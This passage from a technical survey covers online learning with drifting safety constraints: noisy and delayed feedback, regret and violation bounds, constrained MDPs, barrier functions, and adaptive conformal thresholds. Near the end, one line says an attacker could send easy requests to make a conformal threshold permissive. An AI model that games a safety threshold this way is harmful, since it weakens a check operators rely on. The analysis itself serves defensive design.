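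Normal errors are difficult because they make the upper end of the shift's range hard to identify. If the errors had a known maximum size, we could infer the largest shift from the largest readings, so this proof doesn't carry over directly to bounded errors.

### Measuring the same round twice

Aggarwal doesn't study repeated readings, but the construction suggests they could solve the problem. Suppose two reviewers independently measure the constraint value in the same round. In case A they disagree half the time, and in case B they never do. After ten rounds, the chance that case A has produced no disagreement is 1 in 1,024, so the learner can soon tell which case it is in. Averaging over different rounds wouldn't achieve this, because each round can have its own limit.

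This requires three things:

- The readings must concern the same action under the same limit. If the second reading comes after the limit has moved, the movement looks like noise.
- Their errors must be independent. Two reviewers who follow the same flawed guideline make the same mistake, which looks like a movement of the limit. Running one classifier twice on the same answer has the same problem.
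- The operator must be able to pay for the extra readings.

Repeated readings are less effective against normally distributed errors. Averaging $n$ independent readings divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt n$, but Aggarwal's second bound still applies with the smaller $\sigma$. To allow violation of order $\sqrt T$, the number of readings per round would have to grow roughly in proportion to $T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $\sigma=0.2$ and 10,000 rounds would require 400 readings per round.

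### Controlling a budget with noisy readings

In case B, a learner that stays at 0.5 exceeds the limit by 0.2 in about half the rounds and has 0.2 to spare in the others. Over ten thousand rounds these amounts mostly cancel, and the total is typically within about 20 of zero. The two cases therefore don't force a large budget violation.

Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, keeps a running balance $Q_t$ that resembles the shortfall of the battery described earlier. Each round has four steps:

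1. Before acting, the learner computes a weight $w_t=\alpha(e^{\alpha Q_{t-1}}-1)$, where $\alpha$ is of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.
2. It plays $x_t$ and receives the three noisy estimates.
3. It takes a gradient step on the loss plus $w_t$ times the constraint, then projects onto the set of available actions.
4. It clips the reading of the constraint value to between $-1/\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$, adds it to the balance and subtracts a small correction. If the balance is now negative, it resets to zero.

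The reset prevents early slack from offsetting a later excess, but it also biases the balance upward. Suppose the balance is 0 and the reading is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2. The balance then rises to 0.2 or stays at 0, so it grows on average even though the learner is exactly at the limit. LEDGER limits the effect of this bias by using the function $e^{\alpha Q}-\alpha Q-1$, whose slope is the weight and is zero at $Q=0$. For $\alpha=0.01$, such a round raises this function by about 0.000001 on average, compared with about 0.001 for $e^{\alpha Q}-1$, which the earlier penalty methods use.

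Clipping is necessary because the model allows occasional very large errors, and a single one inside the exponential could make the weight enormous. After clipping, a single reading can multiply $e^{\alpha Q}$ by at most $e$, or about 2.7. The learner sets the weight before the new estimates arrive because an error in the value might otherwise coincide with an error in the slope and bias the step. The correction, which partly follows the one Yu and colleagues use for random limits, offsets the regret from shrinking step sizes.

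LEDGER has expected regret of order $\sqrt T$ and expected budget violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. It requires common feasibility but no margin, and the adversary may react to the learner's actions. With exact slopes and $G=D=\sigma=1$, the explicit bounds over a million rounds are about 4,400 for regret and 130,000 for budget violation, or 0.13 per round. Over ten thousand rounds, the budget bound exceeds the largest possible total violation.

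No algorithm can remove the logarithm without giving up $\sqrt T$ regret. To prove this, Aggarwal compares the constraint $\rho(x-1)$, which every action satisfies, with $\rho x$, which only action 0 satisfies. Both have slope $\rho$, and their values differ by $\rho$ at every action, so telling them apart takes about $(\sigma/\rho)^2$ noisy readings. If a learner's expected regret never exceeds $R$, its worst-case expected budget violation is at least

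$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{T\ln\frac{T}{4R}}.$$

For regret of order $\sqrt T$, this bound is of order $\sigma\sqrt{T\log T}$. The logarithm arises because a learner with low regret can hold back only rarely when every action is safe, so it needs strong evidence before it does. Keeping violation lower can make regret linear in $T$. With $\sigma=1$, for example, a learner that keeps its budget violation below $\sqrt T/2$ has worst-case regret of at least $0.09T$. The same bounds hold for terminal violation.

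Both constraints in this proof are fixed, so noise causes violations even without drift. Chaudhary and Kalathil's method avoids violations with high probability despite noise, because it can safely collect readings at a known action that satisfies the constraint with a margin. Under the constraint $\rho x$, the only safe action has no margin.

### Feedback for one option at a time

Aggarwal's learner still receives slopes that show which way to move. If the actions are separate options, such as several versions of a system, the learner has no slope to follow and may find out only how the chosen option performed. This is a multi-armed bandit problem.

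In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues let the losses change arbitrarily and draw each round's constraint values from distributions that can also change. The learner assigns probabilities to $K$ options and draws one. The bounds depend on two quantities:

- The corruption $C$ is the total distance, over all rounds, between the options' average constraint values and a single fixed set of values, chosen to make this total as small as possible.
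- The margin $\rho$ is the amount that some fixed mix of options has to spare, on average, in every round.

Corruption measures brief disturbances well but is less suited to lasting drift. If one option's average constraint value jumps by 0.6 halfway through ten thousand rounds, the variation is 0.6, but $C$ is 3,000.

The table gives the rates, without logarithms, factors of $K$ and a factor of $1/\rho$ that multiplies $C$ in the regret.

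| What the learner sees | Regret | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses and constraints of all options | $\sqrt T+C$ | $\sqrt T+C$ |
| Constraints of all options, loss of the chosen one | $\sqrt T+C$ | $\sqrt T+C$ |
| Loss and constraint of the chosen option only | $\sqrt T+C\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T+C$ |

The comparator only has to satisfy the average constraints in total, so the impossibility theorem applies, and the bounds become useless when $C$ is of order $T$. When $C$ is small, the bounds improve on the constant-fraction guarantee from earlier.

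The last row has higher regret because the learner can exclude a good option by mistake. It averages past readings and rules out any mix of options that looks clearly unsafe. After $N$ readings of an option, corruption can have shifted the average by about $C/N$. If the learner sees the constraints of all options, $N$ grows every round, so the learner soon corrects the mistake. But if it sees only the constraints of the option it chose, an option that looked unsafe early on may get no new readings.

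Stradi and colleagues therefore make the learner try every option $T^\beta$ times at the start. This version requires a single option with a margin, not just a mix. The remaining effect of corruption on regret is at most $(2C/\rho)\,T^{1-\beta}$. For five options, a million rounds, $C=100$ and $\rho=0.5$, the trade-off looks like this:

| $\beta$ | Rounds of exploration | Further regret from corruption |
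| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 5,000 | 400,000 |
| 2/3 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 3/4 | 158,000 | 12,600 |

The exploration rounds also add to the violation bound, because the learner has to try unsafe options as often as safe ones. This may be acceptable for an advertising budget, but not for options that could injure someone. A learner that knew $C$ could allow for the corruption in its estimates and keep both totals at order $\sqrt T+C$ without these rounds. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that a learner that doesn't know $C$ must have higher regret when it gets feedback only on the chosen option.

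These results don't conflict with Aggarwal's lower bounds because they measure violation differently. Stradi and colleagues take the average constraint value of the learner's mix in each round and count it only if it is positive. In case B above, the action 0.5 has an average constraint value of 0, so it would count as no violation, although it exceeds the actual limit in half the rounds. Stradi and colleagues note that the total excess over the actual limits can grow linearly.

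### Late feedback

Accurate feedback can also arrive late. Suppose a learner in the moving-limit example plays the lowest limit it has seen but sees each limit $m$ rounds later than usual. It can repeat an excess for $m$ more rounds before it reacts, so its hard violation is at most $m+1$ instead of 1. If incident reports take a week instead of a day, $m=6$ and the bound is 7.

*Impact of Delays on Constrained Online Convex Optimization* gave an early algorithm for delayed losses and constraints, with sublinear bounds on regret and total constraint violation. In *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Time-varying Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Xiao and Zhang (2022) assume a strict-feasibility margin and prove regret of order $\sqrt{mT}$ and terminal violation of order $m^{3/2}\sqrt T$. They present the violation bound as an improvement on an earlier one of order $m^{1/4}T^{3/4}$,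 but it is smaller only if $m$ is below about $T^{1/5}$, or about 16 for a million rounds.

Newer bounds cover hard violation and a moving comparator, without a margin. Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence*, study constraints that the learner sees exactly but $m$ rounds late. The adversary has to choose them in advance. If the learner knows the comparator's path length $P_T$, the regret is of order

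$$(m+1)^{3/2}\sqrt{(1+P_T)T},$$

and hard violation is larger by at most a factor of order $\log T$. A week's delay in place of a day's multiplies these bounds by about 18.5. If the learner doesn't know $P_T$, the dependence on $T$ is the same as for Supantha and Sinha's gradient-only algorithm.

The algorithm fills in the missing feedback with predictions and corrects each one when the real feedback arrives. Perfect predictions reduce the regret bound to a constant, but the violation bound is still of order $\log T$ if the path length is known and $\sqrt T$ if it isn't. This is partly because the penalty on violation can't yet include the violations of the last $m$ rounds.

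Delay also affects bandit problems. *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (2022) handles random delays by using only readings that arrive within a set number of rounds, and keeps both regret and violation sublinear with high probability. In *Prudent-Banker* (2026), safety instead means not falling far behind a trusted baseline strategy. Its lower bound on regret is of order $\sqrt{T/q}+\sqrt{S/q}$, where $S$ is the sum of all delays and the baseline chooses each option with probability at least $q$. If every reading is $m$ rounds late, $S$ is about $mT$, so the delay term grows like $\sqrt m$.

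### An average run or almost every run?

LEDGER's guarantees apply to the average over many possible runs. An expected violation of 100 could mean about 100 in every run, or 10,000 in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. An operator with a single deployment would usually want a bound that holds with high probability.

Markov's inequality turns a bound on the expected total into one that holds with high probability. If a non-negative total has an expected value of at most $B$, it exceeds $B/p$ with probability at most $p$. But at 99% confidence, the resulting bound is 100 times larger. For LEDGER over a million rounds, this gives 13 million, far more than the largest possible total.

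Direct proofs usually give much better results. With full feedback, the violation bound of Stradi and colleagues contains the term $16\sqrt{T\ln(TK/p)}$ for a single constraint. With five options and a million rounds, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% increases this term by only 21%.

Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, study random constraints with a strict-feasibility margin $\varepsilon$. For failure probability $p$, their regret bound grows only with $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$, but their bound on terminal violation includes a term of order $\sqrt T/(\varepsilon p)$ because that part of the proof uses Markov's inequality. For a million rounds, a margin of 0.1 and 99% confidence, this term is about a million, or 1 per round. They describe their algorithm as the first to control both regret and violation with high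 probability. However, Yu and colleagues, whose own bounds need no margin, credit a 2017 paper by Yu, Neely and Wei with such bounds under the same kind of margin.

Requiring high confidence can also increase regret more when the learner sees less. For strongly convex losses, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the learner sees only the loss of its own action, regret must grow in proportion to $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the failure probability. With noisy gradients, the corresponding factor is $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$. When $p$ is one in a million, these factors are 13.8 and 3.7.

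The impossibility result for hard violation still applies with high-probability bounds. In cases A and B, neither total can exceed $T$, so a total that averages at least a fixed fraction of $T$ must exceed half that amount with a probability that doesn't shrink as the run gets longer.

A high-probability bound also covers only one run. If an operator runs 1,000 copies of a system, and each stays within its bound with 99% probability, about ten will exceed it on average. If the copies rely on the same faulty measurements, many could exceed it at once.

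## What if today's action limits tomorrow's safe choices?

The learners described so far could pick any available action in any round, regardless of their earlier actions. Many real systems can't, because each action changes the state from which the next one starts. For example, a vehicle can't stop instantly, and drawing on a fixed budget leaves less for later actions.

### Braking distance

A vehicle travels at $v = 10$ m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs $v^2/(2\cdot5) = 10$ m to stop. Suppose the boundary of the safe area is 50 m ahead and suddenly moves to 8 m ahead. Even if the vehicle immediately brakes fully, it crosses the boundary 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s and stops 2 m outside. Nothing the vehicle does after the boundary moves can prevent the crossing, although every earlier position was safe.

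A stateless learner that sees each limit before acting can satisfy that limit whenever some available action does. A driver who sees a new boundary before acting may already be going too fast to stop in time. If a vehicle needs 8 m to stop from 8.9 m/s, and a boundary could appear 8 m ahead at any time, the vehicle has to stay below that speed. In general, a system with a state has to stay in recoverable states, meaning those from which some sequence of later actions avoids every violation. These can be a much smaller set than the states that satisfy today's limit. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as a software agent deleting the only copy of a file.

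Many of the earlier bounds hold even if the adversary reacts to the learner's actions, so we could treat the vehicle's changing state as part of the adversary. The bounds would remain true but be much less useful. Common feasibility could fail because of the learner's own choices, as it does once the vehicle is too fast to stop. Regret would also leave out the most important mistakes. A delivery vehicle that burns all its fuel in the first hour has no regret for the rest of the day, because regret compares actions on the losses the vehicle actually faced, and all actions do equally badly with an empty tank.

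When rounds share a limited resource, a single small change in reward can also cause large regret. In an example from *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022), a learner has $T$ rounds but only enough of the resource to act in half of them. The reward for acting is 1 in the first half of the run and either $1+\Delta$ or $1-\Delta$ in the second. If the learner acts in at least $T/4$ rounds of the first half, it has too little of the resource left if the reward rises. If it acts in fewer, it has too much left if the reward falls. An adversary can therefore force regret of at least $T\Delta/4$ against the best plan in hindsight. With 10,000 rounds and $\Delta=0.1$, this is 250, although the reward changed only once, by 0.1. Without the resource limit, the learner would act in every round and have no regret.

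### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model for learning in systems with a state is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of:

- states, such as the vehicle's position and speed
- actions, such as braking or accelerating
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action
- a reward for each action in each state, such as progress along the road
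- a cost for each action in each state, such as 1 for a crash

The learner chooses a policy, which assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. In the results below, it follows the policy for an episode of $H$ steps, and then the system starts again. The constraint is that the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a threshold. If the threshold is 0.01 crashes per episode, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the constraint.

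Much of the earlier theory carries over if we treat an episode as a round and a policy as an action. A policy determines how often the system visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, and for fixed transitions the possible frequencies form a convex set. The main new difficulty is that the transitions are usually unknown, so the set of possible frequencies is too. The learner also observes rewards and costs only for the states it visits.

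Restarting after each episode restores all the learner's choices, however badly the episode went, so an action can limit later choices only within its own episode. This assumption suits a simulator or a game better than a vehicle on a public road.

### Bounds when the process changes

Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let rewards, costs and transitions all change between episodes. Their measure of change, $B$, adds up the changes in all three and in the best safe policy, and the learner has to know it in advance. They compare the learner with the best safe policy of each episode. They measure violation as a total at the end of all episodes, so a cautious episode can offset a dangerous one.

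The learner also needs as input either a margin $\gamma$ by which some policy satisfies the constraint in every episode, or the amount by which the costs and transitions change within each stretch of the run. Ding and Lavaei suggest that a forecast could supply the amount of change, for example in energy systems, where operators already predict demand.

Their algorithm penalizes cost, as the earlier methods do, and periodically discards old data. It also periodically resets its policy to uniformly random actions so that it explores the changed environment. For a million episodes with $B=8$ and $\gamma=1$, their formula gives a reset every 2,500 episodes, ignoring constants. An operator of physical machinery would probably not accept 400 returns to random behavior.

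*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) also requires a margin in every episode but proves zero violation. Its algorithm aims for a slightly tighter constraint than the real one, and over a long run the resulting slack outweighs the violations. The guarantee covers the expected terminal violation, so individual episodes can still be unsafe. When the learner doesn't know $B$, the algorithm tries a different guess in each stretch of the run, finds out whether the guess is unsafe by acting on it, and favors guesses that earned a high reward without breaking the constraint.

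In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) don't let slack in one episode offset excess in another. They let rewards and costs change but keep the transitions fixed. Their bounds depend on the corruption $C$, as in the bandit results above, but here $C$ covers rewards as well as costs. The comparator is again a fixed policy that meets the constraints on average, and the bounds grow linearly when $C$ does.

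The table gives the rates for $T$ episodes in problems with finitely many states, without logarithms or factors for the size of the problem.

| Source | What can change | What the learner must know about the change | Regret | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding and Lavaei, with a known margin | rewards, costs, transitions | $B$ | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\gamma$ | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\gamma$, terminal |
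| Ding and Lavaei, without a margin | rewards, costs, transitions | $B$ and the change within each stretch | $B^{1/3}T^{3/4}$ | $B^{1/3}T^{3/4}$, terminal |
| Wei and colleagues, known $B$ | rewards, costs, transitions | $B$ | $B^{1/3}T^{4/5}$ | zero for very large $T$, terminal |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown $B$ | rewards, costs, transitions | nothing | $B^{1/3}T^{8/9}$ | zero for very large $T$, terminal |
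| Stradi and colleagues | rewards, costs | nothing | $\sqrt T+C$ | $\sqrt T+C$, no offsetting between episodes |

The factors for problem size are large. For a small problem with 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps per episode, $B=8$ and a margin of 1, the first bound in the table falls below the largest possible violation only after about 570 billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. For the same problem, the zero-violation theorem of Wei and colleagues requires more than $10^{65}$ episodes. The theorems show that learning is possible in principle, but they don't give an operator numbers that are usable in practice.

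$C$ again suits brief disturbances better than lasting changes, while for $B$ it is the other way round. Here are the violation bounds for two patterns over a million episodes, with a margin of 1 and ignoring constants, problem size and changes in the best policy:

| Change in the cost of one action | Ding and Lavaei | Stradi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One lasting jump of 0.6, halfway through | 8,400 | 301,000 |
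| 1,000 isolated episodes, each off by 0.6 | 106,000 | 1,600 |

Stradi and colleagues' algorithm is also optimistic about costs. When its data leave a cost uncertain, it assumes the lowest plausible value, so it tends to try policies that might be unsafe and to drop them only once the data show that they are. This keeps the total violation low in the long run, but a careful driver would assume the highest plausible cost instead.

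### Starting from a safe policy

A learner can avoid such trials if it starts from a policy that it knows to be safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) studies learners that must satisfy the constraints in every episode. It proves that their regret can be forced up to order

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho},$$

where $d$ is the starting policy's margin and $\rho$ is the strict-feasibility margin. The second term arises because a starting policy with little slack leaves little room to try anything else. With $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$, the learner may have to rely on the starting policy for about 1,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

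The costs in this result are random, but their distribution doesn't drift. If it drifted, the starting policy could become unsafe, and the evidence from early episodes might no longer apply.

### Barrier functions for a moving boundary

Control theorists usually want safety at every instant, not in total over many episodes. A common tool is the control barrier function, $h(s,t)$, where $s$ is the state and $t$ is the time. A state is safe when $h(s,t)\ge0$, so $h$ has the opposite sign to the constraint functions used so far. The controller must keep $h$ from falling too fast:

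$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial t}+\nabla h\cdot\dot s\ge-\alpha h.$$

Here $\nabla h$ is the slope of $h$ with respect to the state, and $\dot s$ is the rate at which the state changes, which depends on the control. The first term is the change caused by the boundary's own motion. The constant $\alpha>0$ sets how fast $h$ may fall, and this limit tightens as $h$ shrinks until, at $h=0$, no decrease is allowed. The inequality implies $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

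Take a robot whose controller sets its speed directly, and let $h$ be its distance to a boundary ahead. With $\alpha=1$ per second, a robot 8 m from a fixed boundary may drive at up to 8 m/s. If the boundary approaches at 2 m/s, the limit drops to 6 m/s. Within 2 m of the boundary, the robot has to reverse. A controller that left out the boundary's motion would let the robot end up 2 m past it.

Brakes change the speed rather than the position, so the vehicle's barrier has to include both. With $d$ now standing for the distance to the boundary, one choice is

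$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{10},$$

the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Under full braking, the distance to a fixed boundary and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant. If the boundary approaches at up to $w$ m/s, the barrier becomes $d-(v+w)^2/10$, provided that the vehicle can also reverse at $w$. At 10 m/s, the vehicle must then stay 14.4 m away for $w=2$ and 22.5 m away for $w=5$, compared with 10 m for a fixed boundary.

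Barriers rely on a known speed $w$, just as methods for stateless problems rely on a known drift $\delta$. They also need an accurate model of how the state responds to the controls, and enough control authority that every state with $h\ge0$ has an available control satisfying the inequality. A jump from 50 m to 8 m breaks the assumption about $w$. At 10 m/s, the jump instantly takes the fixed-boundary version of $h$ from 40 to −2, where the theory gives no guarantee.

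### Barriers with an uncertain model

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the boundary fixed but lets the dynamics change, as when wind pushes a drone. The controller computes, 100 times a second, which of the controls that satisfy the barrier condition is closest to the planned one. A neural network learns the difference between the assumed dynamics and the real ones. The controller uses the network's recent errors to estimate an error bound $D$ by conformal prediction, a method for calibrating such bounds, and allows for every error up to $D$.

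They tested this on a 38-gram drone that flew a figure of eight between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. It had to stay at least 1 m from each obstacle's center. The results are averages over five flights:

| Controller | Time spent too close | Average distance from the obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier with a worst-case error bound | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| New method, learning after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
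| New method, learning after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Two earlier adaptive barriers | about 53% | 0.06 m |

The worst-case bound was the safest, but the new method let the drone fly closer than that bound did and was far safer than the earlier adaptive barriers. It had no violations in ten simulated trials with forces that changed over time, even though $D$ was meant to cover only 60% of the errors.

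Pan and colleagues used an approximation to estimate $D$ in these simulated trials and the flights. They also derive a bound that doesn't need the approximation, assuming limits on how fast the dynamics and the trajectory can change. With this bound, the simulated robot stayed 2.6 m from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.6 m with the worst-case barrier.

They describe their guarantee as safety at all times with a specified probability, which seems too strong. The drone experiment aimed for 90% coverage at each moment. A 150-second flight has about 15,000 control steps, so the true error could exceed $D$ in about 1,500 of them. A barrier proof needs the condition to hold throughout the flight, and 90% coverage at each moment doesn't imply a 90% chance of that.

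### Blending a learned policy with a safe one

A learned policy can also use a separately designed safe policy as a fallback. The usual design switches to the fallback at the last moment. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the two policies instead:

$$\text{action}=(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{learned action}+\lambda\cdot\text{safe action}.$$

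The weight $\lambda$ rises smoothly from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its edge, where the safe policy takes over completely. The blend also reduces random exploration near the edge, since it multiplies the variance of the learned policy's actions by $(1-\lambda)^2$. Because $\lambda$ changes smoothly, the learned policy keeps getting a useful training signal during interventions, whereas after a hard switch the executed action no longer depends on the learned policy.

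Cao and colleagues trained controllers on four simulated tasks, with five random seeds each, and counted violations:

| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose | Drone | Four-legged robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety mechanism | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Hard switch | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| Blend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blend also scored about 741 on the drone task, compared with 17.5 for the hard switch. The zero-violation results for the drone and the four-legged robot depend on a safety threshold that makes the safe policy take over earlier. With the loosest threshold, the blend averaged one violation in each task.

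The evidence on moving obstacles is much more limited. Cao and colleagues simulated a cart that tried to reach a moving target while two obstacles narrowed its allowed range. The cart stayed within that range in the run they plot, but they give no violation counts or comparison with other methods for this test. Their drone test with changing constraints used a stationary obstacle.

The blend also has the same limits as its fallback. The safe policy and its region of recoverable states come from an approximate model of the dynamics. The algorithm recomputes the region when obstacles move, but a fast obstacle could leave the cart outside it, where no action is certified.

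### Forecasting the constraint

If a system can forecast how conditions will change, it can slow down before it becomes unable to stop. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests this idea on simulated cars merging into traffic. Each episode has a hidden context, such as traffic density or how aggressively others drive, that may change between episodes. The method infers the context from the first moments of an episode and forecasts the contexts of later episodes. It then makes a cautious estimate of the car's future clearance and rejects action sequences that would leave too little.

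Two standard learning algorithms, with three random seeds each, collided in about 5.5% of cases when the context never changed. When it had a 30% chance of changing after each episode, the average rate rose to 17.5%. Tomashevskiy added the method's components one at a time in this setting:

| Version | Collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint that depends on the context | 2.74% |
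| With forecasts | 2.03% |
| With forecasts and calibrated uncertainty | 0.21% |

Forecasting alone contributed little, but allowing for forecast errors reduced collisions by a factor of ten. The full method also cut collisions by more than 90% on three road layouts it hadn't trained on.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It bounds the chance of a violation in the next $n$ steps by $p+nq$, where $p$ and $q$ are the error rates of the context and clearance predictions. If both are 1% and $n=10$, the bound is 11% for each 10-step window. These bounds add up across windows, so after about 90 steps the total exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the filter finds an acceptable action at every step, but in practice it may find none and have to brake.

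The algorithm also doesn't match the proof. It checks the step $k$ steps ahead against the context forecast for $k$ episodes ahead, even though the context stays the same within an episode. The proof uses only the current episode's context.

### Totals over episodes or safety at every instant?

The two approaches could apply to the same vehicle, but they guarantee different things. The episodic bounds need no prior model of the vehicle, limit lost performance, and weaken gradually as the environment changes more. But they allow crashes while the vehicle learns, and usually don't restrict when those crashes happen. A barrier prevents the vehicle from crossing the boundary from the start, provided that the model, the boundary's speed and the brakes all stay within their assumed limits. It doesn't guarantee any performance, because a vehicle that stays parked inside a fixed boundary always satisfies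 the barrier.

A designer can combine them by letting a learning algorithm choose only among controls that satisfy the barrier. The designer then has to measure regret against policies that obey the same barrier, so regret can be low even when an overly cautious barrier causes a large loss of performance.

The episodic bounds also depend on resetting the system between episodes. An injury or a leaked document persists after a reset, so for harms like these the designer needs a guarantee that the constraints hold at every instant, and a model accurate enough to support it.

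## Can a fixed model's error rate be held steady by moving a threshold?

Most of the guarantees so far need either a convex problem or an accurate model of the system. Operators of large language models usually have neither, and retraining a model after each mistake would be slow and expensive. But they can leave the model fixed and adjust a single number, such as the confidence threshold for answering. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a one-line rule that keeps the average error rate close to a chosen target on any sequence of data.

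### The rule

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers. A score measures how badly each candidate fits the model's prediction, and the set contains every candidate whose score is below a threshold. To miss the right answer 10% of the time, the operator sets the threshold so that 90% of past right answers scored below it. This works while new cases resemble old ones, but after a shift the sets may miss the right answer much more often.

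Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed 10% with a working level $\alpha_t$. The threshold in round $t$ is the value that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past scores fall below, so a lower level gives a larger set. Once the right answer is known, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise, and the level moves to

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\gamma$ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès use $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$ in their experiments. An error then lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes undo one error.

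They tested the rule on stock volatility forecasts. Sets with a fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive sets' error rate, averaged over two-year windows, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

### Why the average comes out right

Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds and rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

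The level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next round can't be an error and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next round must be an error and the level falls. Each update is smaller than $\gamma$, so the level stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Therefore

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

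With $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.1$, $\gamma=0.005$ and ten thousand rounds, the right-hand side is $0.905/50$, or about 0.018. The bound is tighter for too many errors than for too few. The level starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.105, so the error rate can exceed the target by at most $0.105/50=0.0021$, which means at most 1,021 errors instead of 1,000.

The proof doesn't require a convex loss or even a good model. A bad model has the same error rate as a good one, but its sets are larger.

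### How errors can cluster

In the terms used earlier, the constraint value is $\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha$. Terminal violation, which lets slack in some rounds offset excess in others, is at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/\gamma=21$ regardless of the run's length. Hard violation still grows linearly, because the rule holds the error rate at 10% rather than driving it towards zero.

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the same sum to any $K$ consecutive rounds. The error rate over those rounds exceeds $\alpha$ by the drop in the level divided by $K\gamma$. Since the level can drop by at most $1+2\gamma$, the number of errors beyond the $\alpha K$ allowed is at most $1/\gamma+2$, which is 202 here. An excess this large requires an earlier period with few errors, which raises the level. For example, 1,800 rounds without an error raise the level from 0.1 to 1, and the next 223 rounds could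 then all be errors. An attacker could exploit this by sending easy requests until the threshold is very permissive.

If the operator never lets the level $\alpha_t$ rise above 0.1, the quantity $(0.1-\alpha_t)/\gamma$ follows the same rule as the battery's shortfall in the definition of budget violation: an error adds 0.9, a success subtracts 0.1, and the quantity never falls below zero. Budget violation is then at most 21, and at most 23 errors can occur in a row. On an easy sequence, however, the cap keeps the system more cautious than the target requires.

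### Choosing the step size

A larger $\gamma$ gives a smaller bound and a faster response to a shift. But with $\gamma=0.05$, three errors in a row lower the level from 0.1 to below zero, and the system then returns every possible answer for several rounds. Gibbs and Candès suggest setting $\gamma$ proportional to the square root of how far the ideal level moves per round, though an operator usually doesn't know how far it moves.

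A constant step also has a drawback when the data don't shift. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the ideal threshold is fixed, and its number of errors over ten thousand rounds has a standard deviation of 30. The update allows at most 21 errors above the target, so it has to correct for chance errors as if they came from a shift, which makes the sets too large after an unlucky run.

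Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study methods that keep the average error rate within order $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every sequence. They count the rounds in which such a method errs and an ideal one doesn't, or the reverse. On data without drift, the smallest count any such method can guarantee is of order $T^{\max(1/2,\,\beta)}$. Learning the threshold from data already leads to a count of order $T^{1/2}$, so the requirement doesn't raise the order when $\beta$ is at most $1/2$. A constant step corresponds to $\beta=1$, where the count is linear in $T$.

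Shrinking the steps in proportion to $t^{-(1-\beta)}$ helps, but still leads to order $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$ disagreements. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 disagreements for $\beta=1/2$ and 10,000 rounds, whereas Gui and colleagues get 100 by using an ordinary conformal threshold and overriding it only when the error total is about to leave its allowed range.

### Meeting the target without being useful

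A system can meet a 10% target without using its model at all. It returns every possible answer in nine rounds and no answer in the tenth, then repeats. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, use regret to rule this out. Let $S_t$ be the smallest threshold that would have included the right answer in round $t$. The quantile loss of a threshold $s$ is

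$$\max\{(1-\alpha)(S_t-s),\;\alpha(s-S_t)\},$$

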